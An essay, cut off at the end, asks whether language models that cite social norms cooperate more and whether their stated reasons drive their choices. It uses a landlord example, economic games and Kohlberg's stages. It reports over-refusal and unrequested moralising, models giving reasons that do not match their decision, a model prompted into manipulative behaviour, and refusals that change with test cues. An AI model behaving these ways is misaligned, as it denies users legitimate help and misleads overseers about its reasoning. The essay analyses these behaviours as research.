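# Do language models that cite social norms cooperate more?

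## What is being asked?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce moral reasons for what they do. When a model turns down a request, its reply may mention trust or harm, and when it shares points with another player in an economic game, its reply may mention fairness. Norm-citing language here means text that appeals to fairness, promises, social contracts, duties or consequences for others. Researchers have begun to ask whether models that produce such text also cooperate more, and whether the reasons in the text are connected to how the model reached its choice.

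Suppose a landlord has an empty flat and a prospective tenant who wants a week to think. He asks a model to write to her that the offer lapses on Friday at noon. He tells the model that the deadline is false, that nobody else has applied, and that he wants her to sign before she looks at other flats. The model refuses. It replies that agreements depend on trust and that a false deadline could push her into a lease she would otherwise have turned down.

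Real refusals can read much like this one. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) quotes the reply of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old, small model from Meta, to a user who wanted a book on how to manipulate someone emotionally. The model refused on the grounds that manipulation can damage relationships and trust, and that people should respect each other's boundaries and autonomy. It then gave unrequested advice on listening and empathy.

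### Words, conduct and process

Someone watching the landlord's exchange could learn about the words, the conduct, and the decision process. The words are the sentences about trust and harm. The conduct here is that the landlord did not get his letter. The decision process is the computation that produced the choice, whether or not any text reports it.

What a model says about norms can differ from what it does, though the two are easy to confuse because most of what a chatbot does consists of text. A model could write a fine paragraph about trust and then append the letter, Friday deadline included, "as an example of what to avoid". It could also decline in five words and give no reason. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith describe the character the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, explicitly allows Claude to keep its reasons for declining to itself,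 provided it is open about declining. The document also lists unrequested moralising among the faults of an assistant. Counting moral phrases would give the short refusal a score of zero, although the tenant is just as well off as if the model had explained itself.

The decision process is harder to determine. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities made a related distinction in a *Nature* paper, summarised in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. They point to a case in which models gave different, sometimes directly opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether the prompt asked for a brief open reply or offered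 multiple choice. The two versions did not differ in any morally relevant way, so something else must have changed the answers.

### Where the words come from

Part of the reason for keeping words and process apart is how developers make these models. In the first stage of training, a model receives an enormous amount of text and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more probable next time. After enough of this training, the model can continue almost any kind of document, a lease or a scam letter as readily as an ethics textbook.

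Further training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters who saw the landlord's request would probably prefer a refusal to a deceptive letter, and perhaps a considerate refusal to a curt one. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, suggest that this stage may be why some models play so generously in economic games, but they did not test this. Raters see only the answers, not the computation behind them, so they can reward a refusal and a sentence about trust together without anyone having checked whether the one depends on the other.

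Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the written steps can affect what follows. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a list of reasoning steps and then a conclusion while it played a game about contributing to a common project. The five steps in one trial were to clarify the objective, go through the consequences of cooperating, go through those of defecting, compare the outcomes, and consider the uncertainty while ensuring self-interest.

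Such a list may partly record the decision process, but it is also output, shaped by the same kinds of training as any other output. A lot of computation happens at every token without appearing in words. Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. That is an aim of training, and only experiments can establish how far a given model meets it.

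### Two kinds of manipulative request

"Manipulative request" can mean two things, and each needs a different experiment. A user can ask the model for help manipulating someone else, as the landlord does, or can try to manipulate the model itself.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gives a usable definition of what both have in common. Rational persuasion supplies facts, reasons and evidence, and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that person's capacity to reason. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation, and the Friday deadline is a clear example. On this account, the letter would cause the tenant "process harm" even if she saw through it, because the attempt itself fails to respect her ability to decide for herself. If she believed the letter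 and signed a bad lease, she would also suffer "outcome harm".

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) examines requests to manipulate a third party. It introduces a test of what models will try to persuade a user into. One of its instructions is to talk people into joining the terrorist group ISIS. The test measures whether the model makes the attempt, regardless of whether anyone would be convinced. Models don't always refuse such requests. Akbulut and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could produce manipulative behaviour when they prompted it to.

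*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user tries to manipulate the model. A version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had correctly answered a multiple-choice question about harmful requests. The user, whose script called for appeals to authority, then insisted three times that the right answer was a different option, which involved searching the internet for a fake phone number for a named man. The model politely disagreed each time and kept its answer.

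The landlord could do both at once. If he also lies to the model, saying that another applicant really will sign on Friday, the model writes the letter in good faith and the tenant receives a falsehood. This would reveal almost nothing about how the model treats deception, because the model didn't know there was any. If he is open about the lie but keeps pressing after a refusal, claiming that his lawyer has approved the wording, the request tests whether the model continues to refuse under pressure. An experimenter who doesn't separate these cases will have trouble interpreting a compliant answer.

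### Cooperation with whom?

The model in the example did not cooperate with the landlord, its user, because it refused the clear task he gave it. The refusal was cooperative towards the tenant, since it spared her a loss and preserved the condition under which she and the landlord could make a fair agreement. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a model's principals, whose instructions it should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, who give it no instructions but whose interests still count. They compare the model to a contractor who builds what the client wants but will not break the safety codes that protect other people.

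The honesty rules in their document cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Whether Claude should help someone else deceive falls under the rules about avoiding harm. A letter sent in the landlord's name is his assertion, so this guidance would support a refusal that cites harm to the tenant, but not one that says "I cannot lie."

Cooperation can also harm everyone outside it. Suppose two landlords own most of the flats in a town and agree not to undercut each other. Both keep their word and trust each other to do so, and their tenants pay higher rents. Models acting for the landlords could write at length and with apparent sincerity about promises and mutual trust while keeping rents high. "More cooperative" therefore means little unless we know who is cooperating and who is harmed.

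### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists and psychologists study cooperation with social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version of the best-known one, in which Tanya and Cinque are held in separate cells after a bank robbery and a prosecutor lets each choose to confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Cooperating here means staying silent, which helps the two robbers but not the bank.

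Li and Shirado gave language models a version of the prisoner's dilemma that uses points instead of a crime. Two players start with 100 points each, and each either keeps them all or gives them all to the other, who receives double. Both end with 200 if they both give and 100 if they both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with 0 and the other with 300. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the traditional names for these payoffs: the reward (200), the punishment (100), the temptation (300) and the sucker's payoff (0). Keeping yields 100 points more than giving whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about points will keep.

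The wording of the prompt may also lead a model to mention a norm. Li and Shirado tell the model that everything else, including the "trust level", is uncertain, so a model that mentions trust may only be repeating a word from its instructions.

### The public goods game

With more than two players the usual design is the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a version of it with language models. Each player's payoff is

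payoff = tokens kept + (multiplier / number of players) × total contributions

For example, four players each start with 20 tokens, and the pool is multiplied by 1.6. If all of them contribute everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each player gets 32. If one keeps his tokens, the other three put in 60, which grows to 96 and gives each of the four players 24. The free-rider also has the 20 tokens he kept, so he ends with 44. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20.

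| Choices | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute, one keeps | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes, three keep | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

The dilemma comes from the fraction in the formula, which here is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. Whatever the others do, a player who contributes a token gets 0.4 of a token back and loses 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6 tokens. The game is a dilemma whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

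People are also tempted to contribute nothing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with these same numbers over ten rounds. When players could not punish each other, between 53 and 75 percent contributed nothing in the last round. The instructions used the neutral word "project" so that players would respond to the incentives rather than to loaded wording.

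Such games are useful for studying norm-citing language because they measure conduct as a number, which researchers can compare with what the players say. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each of their seven artificial players for a contribution and a verbal justification, using a prompt that gave no hint about goals or expected norms. They counted 15 or more tokens out of 20 as a high contribution and 5 or fewer as free-riding. One weakness is that a model has no use for points, so giving them up is a sacrifice only because the prompt defines it as one.

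### Prediction and cause

Suppose a researcher collects 200 justifications from such a game. The model contributes everything in 80 of the 100 rounds where it mentions fairness, but in only 50 of the 100 where it doesn't. (The figures are invented.) Reading the justification therefore helps to predict the contribution. That may be enough for some purposes, such as identifying likely free-riders in a group of artificial agents.

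To find out whether fairness had any part in the model's choice, the researcher has to change the facts on which the stated reason depends. She might tell the model that the other three players are rows in a spreadsheet and that nobody will receive their points. If it still contributes as often as before, fairness to the others was probably not why it contributed. In the tenant's case, she could make the deadline real, with a second applicant due to sign on Friday, and ask for the same letter. If the model refuses again in the same words, the false deadline was probably not why it refused the first time.

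A phrase can predict a choice without causing it, if training rewarded the two together. That link may well break if someone instructs a free-riding model to speak warmly of fairness. Conversely, if every model in a sample mentions fairness in every round, the mention is useless for predicting their choices, even if fairness decides what some of them do.

The subject divides into two questions. The first is whether norm-citing language predicts cooperation. Answering it requires many paired records of what models say and what they do, with the beneficiaries of the cooperation identified. The second is whether the cited norms cause the cooperation. Researchers have to intervene to answer this, because it concerns the decision process and whether a stated reason is sincere, in the sense that the choice would change without it.

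## When is a stated reason the real reason?

The best-known example of good conduct with an uncertain reason behind it is the shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. He may do this because fairness requires it, or only "so as not to lose customers", in the words of the translation in *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*. Kant says that a shopkeeper with the second motive acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that only acting from duty has moral worth.

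If every other shop in town closes, the shopkeeper who feared losing customers can start to overcharge children, while the one who acts from duty has no new reason to. So the distinction is useful even to someone who doesn't care about moral worth, because it helps predict what each man will do when circumstances change.

Donald Davidson generalised the point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman leaves a party early. She has an exam in the morning, and she has also just seen her former husband come in. Either would be a good reason to go, and if anyone asks, she mentions the exam. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to leave. By the same standard, harm to the prospective tenant is a good reason to refuse the landlord's letter whatever goes on inside the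 model, so the model's mentioning that harm doesn't show that it caused the refusal.

### What sincerity would require of a model

John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) gives each type of speech act a sincerity condition, the mental state that a speaker expresses by performing it. A promise is sincere if the speaker intends to keep it, and an assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it. A model that replies "I won't write this because it would mislead her" asserts both that the letter would mislead the tenant and that this is why it declines. To be sincere in Searle's sense, the model would have to believe both claims.

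Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, in a language model could count as a belief. Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, so on his view nothing in a language model would satisfy the condition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other positions. Montemayor argued that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals of its own. Attah allows that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, because they select among many things they could say. Shanahan and colleagues treat a chatbot's first-person talk as role play, so "I care about trust" would be something like an actor's line.

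A more modest candidate is an internal state that tracks whether the letter would mislead the tenant and also influences the answer. Researchers have found such states in simple settings. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment on a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the experimenters altered that representation. The alteration matters because a model can contain information without using it.

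The second belief, about why the model declines, is more demanding because it would need a state that tracks the model's own decision process. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting beliefs aside and using Davidson's "because" as their standard. Under this working definition, a reason is sincere if the choice depends on it. A person who honestly believes a mistaken account of her own motives meets Searle's condition but not this one, because her choice doesn't depend on the reason she gives.

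### When two reasons are each enough

Simple dependence sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose the landlord's letter also contains the false claim that the flat has passed a gas safety inspection, and suppose the model would refuse to write either falsehood on its own.

| | Safety claim is false | Safety claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline is false** | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Deadline is real** | Refuses | Writes the letter |

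The landlord's request belongs in the top left cell. If he makes the deadline real and changes nothing else, the model still refuses because of the false safety claim about the gas inspection. If he corrects only that claim, the model still refuses because of the false deadline. A test of simple dependence would therefore count both reasons as insincere, although the model plainly refuses because of both.

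The usual fix is to remove the competing reason before testing the one the model gave. In the right-hand column, the safety claim is true and the refusal does depend on the deadline. This shows that the deadline can determine whether the model refuses, but not quite that it did so in the original request, where the gas inspection may have caused the refusal before the deadline had any effect. Behaviour alone can't show which happened, since the model refuses either way.

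A response can also depend on the stated reason without being made for that reason. Davidson later gave the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought of letting go so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he did not let go in order to fulfil it. Similarly, if training had taught a model to refuse any message containing the word "false", its refusal would depend on the deadline being false, because an honest landlord would have no reason to use the word, but the tenant's interests would play no part in the refusal.

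### Four processes behind one refusal

At least four processes could produce the refusal of the landlord's letter, along with the same sentences about trust.

- The cited harm decides. Something in the computation registers that the letter would mislead the tenant, and without that the model would write it.
- Surface cues decide. The wording resembles requests that the model learned to refuse, and the model composes the explanation afterwards, because explanations of that kind usually follow refusals.
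- Signs of a test decide. The landlord confesses his scheme more neatly than real landlords do, and the model gives the answer that testers reward.
- An unstated consideration decides. The company running the service may, for example, have told the model to draft no notices to tenants and to keep that instruction to itself.

These processes would produce different responses to variations on the request. In one variation, the tenant is a friend who has agreed to receive the message as a joke, so it no longer deceives her. In another, the landlord states the same facts in different words. In a third, the request arrives among ordinary correspondence, with nothing to suggest a test.

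| What decides | Tenant is in on the joke | Same facts, new wording | No signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the tenant | Writes it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Surface cues | Refuses, if the cues remain | May write it | Refuses |
| Signs of a test | Refuses | Refuses | Writes it |
| Ban on tenant notices | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The processes can combine, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the predictions concern rates of refusal. The word "joke" may itself make the model more likely to comply. Other unstated considerations would also be harder to detect than a ban on notices. For example, a model that refused because the landlord might be sued would write the letter if the tenant knew it was a joke, but so would a model that refused because the tenant might be harmed. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs a case in which the tenant would suffer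 but nobody could sue. Similarly, finding out whether Kant's shopkeeper is honest only to keep his customers requires a town with no other shop.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect what a model chooses. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine recent models in simulated jobs that each ended in a choice between acting and holding back. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a developing chemical leak, but has orders to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario that kept every number and every morally relevant fact, and ran each version 100 times. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model acted by 99 percentage points. A consideration equally present in both wordings can't explain that difference by itself. But this was the largest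 shift, and the researchers deliberately made both options defensible, so a small change could tip the choice. A model's choice about a plainly deceptive letter may well be more stable.

A model can also discuss a moral consideration at length and then decide against it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) assembled 1,290 requests for help getting around rules. Most of the rules had an obvious defect, such as being imposed retroactively or by an authority with no standing. The 18 model configurations tested did not give the requested help in 75.4 percent of the cases with a defective rule, and more than half of those refusals discussed the defect.

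Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' capacity to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. That is a little too strong. The defects evidently made some difference, since the models helped with 24.6 percent of requests against defective rules and only 4.2 percent of requests against sound ones. Human reviewers also found that the automated judge too readily credited replies with engaging with a rule's defect. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat moral discussion in a reply as a record of why the model helped or refused.

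### The facsimile problem

"A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence and names the "facsimile problem", which is that a model may produce the right outputs, including moral vocabulary, through a process that does not resemble the reasoning those outputs appear to express. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert point out in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) that nothing in the architecture of language models rules this out.

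A model may also have read the standard moral test questions and published commentary on them during training. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are new to every model. According to UAB Reporter, one of their examples combines artificial insemination with a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want tests that vary relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable if it protects a surprise party, and a competent model should take that into account but not be influenced by the day of the week. The tenant's consent to the joke is also a relevant detail. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that later ones might.

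Henselmans and colleagues tried to detect imitated reasoning by questioning models about their arguments. They gave nine models 200 difficult dilemmas and separated the reasoning before each verdict from the justification after it. A judge model classified the type of argument in each, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked critical questions suited to that type. The models generally defended their arguments well. But for every model the researchers could compare, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument on at least 20 percent of the dilemmas.

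It's a warning sign when a model gives one argument while deciding and another when explaining its decision, since at least one of the two texts omits something. But the change is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can also decide by weighing consequences and then explain the decision by citing a rule she accepts just as firmly. Moreover, the researchers had only the provider's summary of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning. Good answers under questioning are even weaker evidence of the real reason, because a capable lawyer can defend every step of an argument that never persuaded her. Henselmans and colleagues, by contrast, expect a facsimile of reasoning to fail when someone challenges its individual steps.

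In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far. An earlier benchmark had scored models' moral analyses against lists of criteria written by philosophers, and the best models reached only about 60 to 75 percent. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria themselves. The lists from three frontier models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of what the philosophers had included. A very small model, with about three billion parameters, captured 81.2 percent, so the task may not be demanding. The result is still evidence against the idea that models miss the relevant considerations. But it is weak evidence about which considerations affect their decisions, because a model that can list nearly every good reason for refusing can easily give one after it has already decided to refuse.

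### If the conduct is reliable, does the process matter?

Some philosophers would accept a stated reason even if it doesn't describe how the decision was made. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models have no moral understanding and argues that they don't need any before people deploy them. Brophy's test is whether a system reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. The system must respond to morally relevant factors, remain open to correction, and give explanations that satisfy the people affected. An explanation can be a reconstruction rather than a causal history of the decision, as long as it is intelligible and rests on accepted norms. Brophy calls this standard "sound confabulation".

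Brophy's position has considerable merit. The tenant is equally safe whatever process produced the refusal, and demanding insight into billions of internal numbers could rule out systems that behave better than the available people. The position also overlaps with the test of dependence. A system that responds to morally relevant factors will write the letter when the tenant knows it is a joke and refuse when she doesn't, which is what sincerity requires on the working definition. But Brophy gives up the link between a particular explanation and a particular choice.

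That link matters because calling a model reliable means predicting how it will behave in untested cases. Two models can refuse to write the same hundred deceptive letters for landlords, one because the letters would cause harm and the other because of how the requests are phrased. If a landlord makes the same kind of request more tactfully, only the first model will refuse. Haas and colleagues similarly say that moral competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". So even someone who cares only about a model's conduct has a practical reason to investigate the process behind it. That reason becomes weaker as the tested situations cover more of those in which people will use the model.

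### People misreport their reasons too

People would fail many of these tests. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a general theory of why people choose things, and that an onlooker could have given the same explanation.

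Jonathan Haidt applied the idea to morality in "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001). His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, tell nobody, and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then cite the danger of inbreeding or emotional damage, although the story rules out both. When someone points this out, they tend to keep their verdict and look for another reason. Haidt compared moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client, rather than the truth-seeking judge most people imagine.

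In an experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face they found more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed people's moral opinions and secretly reversed some of the statements after people had rated them. About 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it.

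Given these findings, a model's wrong account of its reasons doesn't prove that it can't respond to reasons, since by that standard hardly any person would be a moral agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against "anthropocentric bias", Millière and Rathkopf's term for, among other things, holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either. It also notes that comparisons between people and models are often uneven, because human participants may get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

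A made-up reason is a poor guide to future behavior whether it comes from a person or a language model, so the fact that people also make up reasons doesn't make a model's reasons more reliable. The human experiments also focus on influences that are easy to miss, such as an item's position in a row. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report the real cause correctly when it is obvious and plausible. For example, someone who turns down a job because it pays half her current salary usually knows that the pay was the reason.

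People also have safeguards that make up for their unreliable explanations. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar considers the objection that demanding coherence from models holds them to a higher standard than people meet. He replies that accountability institutions, informal enforcement by others, and a shared moral psychology limit human incoherence, and that models may need equivalents. He adds that human limits shouldn't cap what we ask of AI systems. It is also reasonable to want better evidence about models than we accept about each other, because an experimenter can put the landlord's request to the same model a thousand times with one fact changed and no memory carried over between attempts, which nobody can do with a shopper.

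### Insincerity, honest error and hypocrisy

A stated reason can fail the test of dependence without being a lie. Suppose the model's chain of thought contains the sentence "this is probably a test, so I should refuse", but its reply to the landlord mentions only trust between landlords and tenants. If the suspicion caused the refusal, the reply is insincere in the ordinary sense, because the model had registered one reason and gave another. Now suppose instead that the landlord's phrasing triggered the refusal and nothing in the model represented that fact. The sentence about trust is then a plausible reconstruction, like the shoppers' remarks about quality. It is learned phrasing that gives a false account of the decision, but the nearest human equivalent is an honest error about oneself. Neither problem arises when a model declines without giving a reason.

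Hypocrisy is professing a standard and then acting or judging against it elsewhere. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues accused two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, of hypocrisy. They defined an answer as hypocritical when an abstract value conflicts with a judgement about a concrete case. For example, it is hypocritical to rate fairness as highly relevant to right and wrong and then see nothing wrong with an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon. Two conflicting answers at the same level of abstraction are only inconsistent. Both models were reasonably consistent within a questionnaire about values and within a set of short scenarios, but their answers to the questionnaire contradicted their answers to the scenarios.

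Nunes and colleagues concede that their definition of hypocrisy is partly stipulated and that "deception" is probably the wrong word for a model that contradicts itself. Their test compares a model's statements with its other statements, but hypocrisy ordinarily means acting against what one says. For example, a model might lecture a landlord about trust and an hour later write "only two left" for a shop with a full warehouse. Even that would not settle whether the lecture was sincere, because concern for the tenant may have decided the first case and had no influence on the second.

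## How does training teach norm language, and does it change conduct?

A model can learn both to refuse and to talk about trust from the same rewards, without learning to connect the two. Suppose the landlord's request is one of many thousands of prompts used in the later stage of training. The model writes several answers, and a reward model scores each one. The reward model is a second model that developers have trained to predict what raters prefer. The scores below are invented to illustrate this.

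| Answer | Score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | 0.1 | Lower |
| Refuses in five words | 0.5 | About the same |
| Refuses and mentions trust | 0.9 | Higher |

The model now refuses and mentions trust more often. But a model that refuses any message containing the word "false" and then adds a sentence about trust gets a reward of 0.9, and so does a model that refuses because the letter would mislead the tenant. If these two processes produce the same behaviour on every training prompt, the rewards don't favour either.

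Developers can distinguish a model that reacts to the word "false" from one that responds to harm by adding prompts in which the tenant knows the letter is a joke, and giving a reward for writing it. Only the model that reacts to the word then loses points, so the rewards teach both norm language and a choice that depends on the harm.

The position of the stated reason also matters. A sentence about trust can influence a refusal if it comes earlier, in the chain of thought, but not if it comes afterward. Rewarding good choices therefore also strengthens whatever reasoning in the chain of thought leads to them. But if a judge scores the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing its choices.

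Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared rewarding reasoning with rewarding actions. Three small and medium-sized models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copied their previous move. Singh rewarded all the trained versions for points, one version also for moral moves, and another also for moral reasoning, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored. Singh then gave the models 30 unrelated stories with four possible actions each, and scored their choices for harm, deception and similar faults, with 0 as the best score.

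The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.048 before training, 0.035 after the reward for moves and 0.032 after the reward for reasoning. A smaller model from the same family got slightly worse under both rewards, going from 0.050 to 0.072 and 0.067 respectively. These differences are too small to show that either reward is better for conduct. The reward for reasoning also depended partly on the moves, because the judge gave marks for reasoning that supported the chosen move.

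Singh uses the term "articulacy-commitment gap" for the possibility that rewarding reasoning produces moral language without moral behaviour, and thinks this happened in a still smaller model. That explanation is doubtful, because the judge gave this model almost the same score every time, and a reward that hardly varies gives a model little to learn from, even about wording. Singh also suggests, more plausibly, that when scores do vary, a model can learn that the judge gives higher scores to long answers, hedging or the names of ethical theories, all of which it can supply without changing its move.

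### Thirteen models on Kohlberg's scale

The best-known argument that this has happened on a large scale uses a theory from developmental psychology. Beginning in the 1950s, Lawrence Kohlberg told people stories, such as one about Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that might save her. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal it and, more importantly, why. He sorted the reasons into six stages, and believed that people pass through these stages in order. Stages 1 and 2 are "preconventional", 3 and 4 "conventional", and 5 and 6 "post-conventional".

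*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied these stages to language models. The table shows its overall results beside the approximate distribution it uses for human adults. The sample refusals of the landlord's letter are invented.

| Stage | The reason appeals to | A refusal at this stage | Models | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | "I'd get into trouble." | 0% | 5% |
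| 2 | Self-interest | "I'd gain nothing by it." | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Others' expectations | "A good assistant wouldn't." | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | "The rules forbid it." | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Social contract and rights | "Agreements need honest terms." | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | "Nobody may use a person as a mere tool." | 31% | 5% |

The 13 models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and several smaller open models. Each responded to six dilemmas: Heinz, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food, and a broken promise. Kasat and colleagues used one prompt that only asked for an answer, one that told the model to reason step by step, and one that told it to reply as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers for each combination, more than 600 in all, and had other language models assign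 the stages.

Of the answers, 86 percent were at stage 5 or 6. The average stage was 5.20 with the plain prompt and 5.61 with the philosopher prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. By dilemma, the average ranged from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00.

Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that alignment training rewards answers that mention rights, dignity and universal principles, so models learn to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally produces such reasoning in people. They call this "moral ventriloquism". They also describe "moral decoupling", in which a model gives a justification at stage 5 or 6 but makes a choice that fits stage 3 or 4. The gap between justification and choice was largest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B,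 Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest models with special training in reasoning.

### How good is the case for ventriloquism?

The scale may explain much of the high scores. Developers train models to respect rights and avoid harm, and Kohlberg's top stages consist largely of appeals to rights and principles. A model that had fully absorbed those principles would get the same score as one that had learned only the words. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, which had similar training and may favour the same language. The average scores they gave differed by only 0.12 of a stage, but a shared bias would also produce close scores.

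Kasat and colleagues recognise the risk of circularity and offer a partial control, a coding model that they say had less moral training. They report that it uses a sparser moral vocabulary and scores lower. The vocabulary was sparser, but the model's average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size. A proper control would compare the same model before and after alignment training. Without one, the high scores could also come from pretraining, since published discussions of the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem are full of principles.

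Uniform scores are weak evidence that models ignore the details of a dilemma. When nearly every answer is at one of the top two stages, the scores can't differ much, and two answers can both appeal to a social contract while weighing quite different facts. The models' choices also varied between dilemmas. Almost all chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and almost all chose to follow it in the doctor's. This makes it hard to accept the claim that they gave logically indistinguishable answers to different problems.

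Kasat and colleagues also report conflicting figures for the distance between models and people. They measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They give a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models in one place, but say elsewhere that every model is above 0.60. The combined percentages in the table above give a divergence of about 0.36. Any model whose answers were all at stages 5 and 6 would have a divergence of at least 0.61.

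The higher range therefore fits a different chart in the paper, where only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o give any stage 4 answers, at about 11 percent each. Stage 4 answers would then make up less than 2 percent of all answers, but the table puts them at 10 percent. The models' answers cluster at the top of the scale in both the chart and the table, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

Decoupling between stated reasoning and choice matters more for whether the stated reasons are sincere, but the overall result goes against the headline claim of decoupling. Kasat and colleagues measured the association between reasoning and choice with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found a strong association of 0.61. This doesn't show that the reasoning produced the choices, because the dilemma may have influenced both. But it does make decoupling an exception, so claims of it need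 good evidence of their own.

That evidence depends on assigning stages to choices, which Kohlberg's scheme was not designed to do. Someone can steal the drug out of self-interest or refuse to steal it out of principle. One of the paper's charts nevertheless treats rule-breaking as the principled choice. By that standard, a model would appear decoupled if it said the doctor should tell the truth because patients have a right to decide for themselves, even though that reason supports its choice.

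Kasat and colleagues show that current models write about dilemmas in the language of rights and principles almost regardless of the prompt, but they don't establish that this language has no effect on what the models do. Testing for an effect requires comparing a model's judgement with its action in the same situation, preferably across models that differ only in their training.

### One base model, two kinds of training

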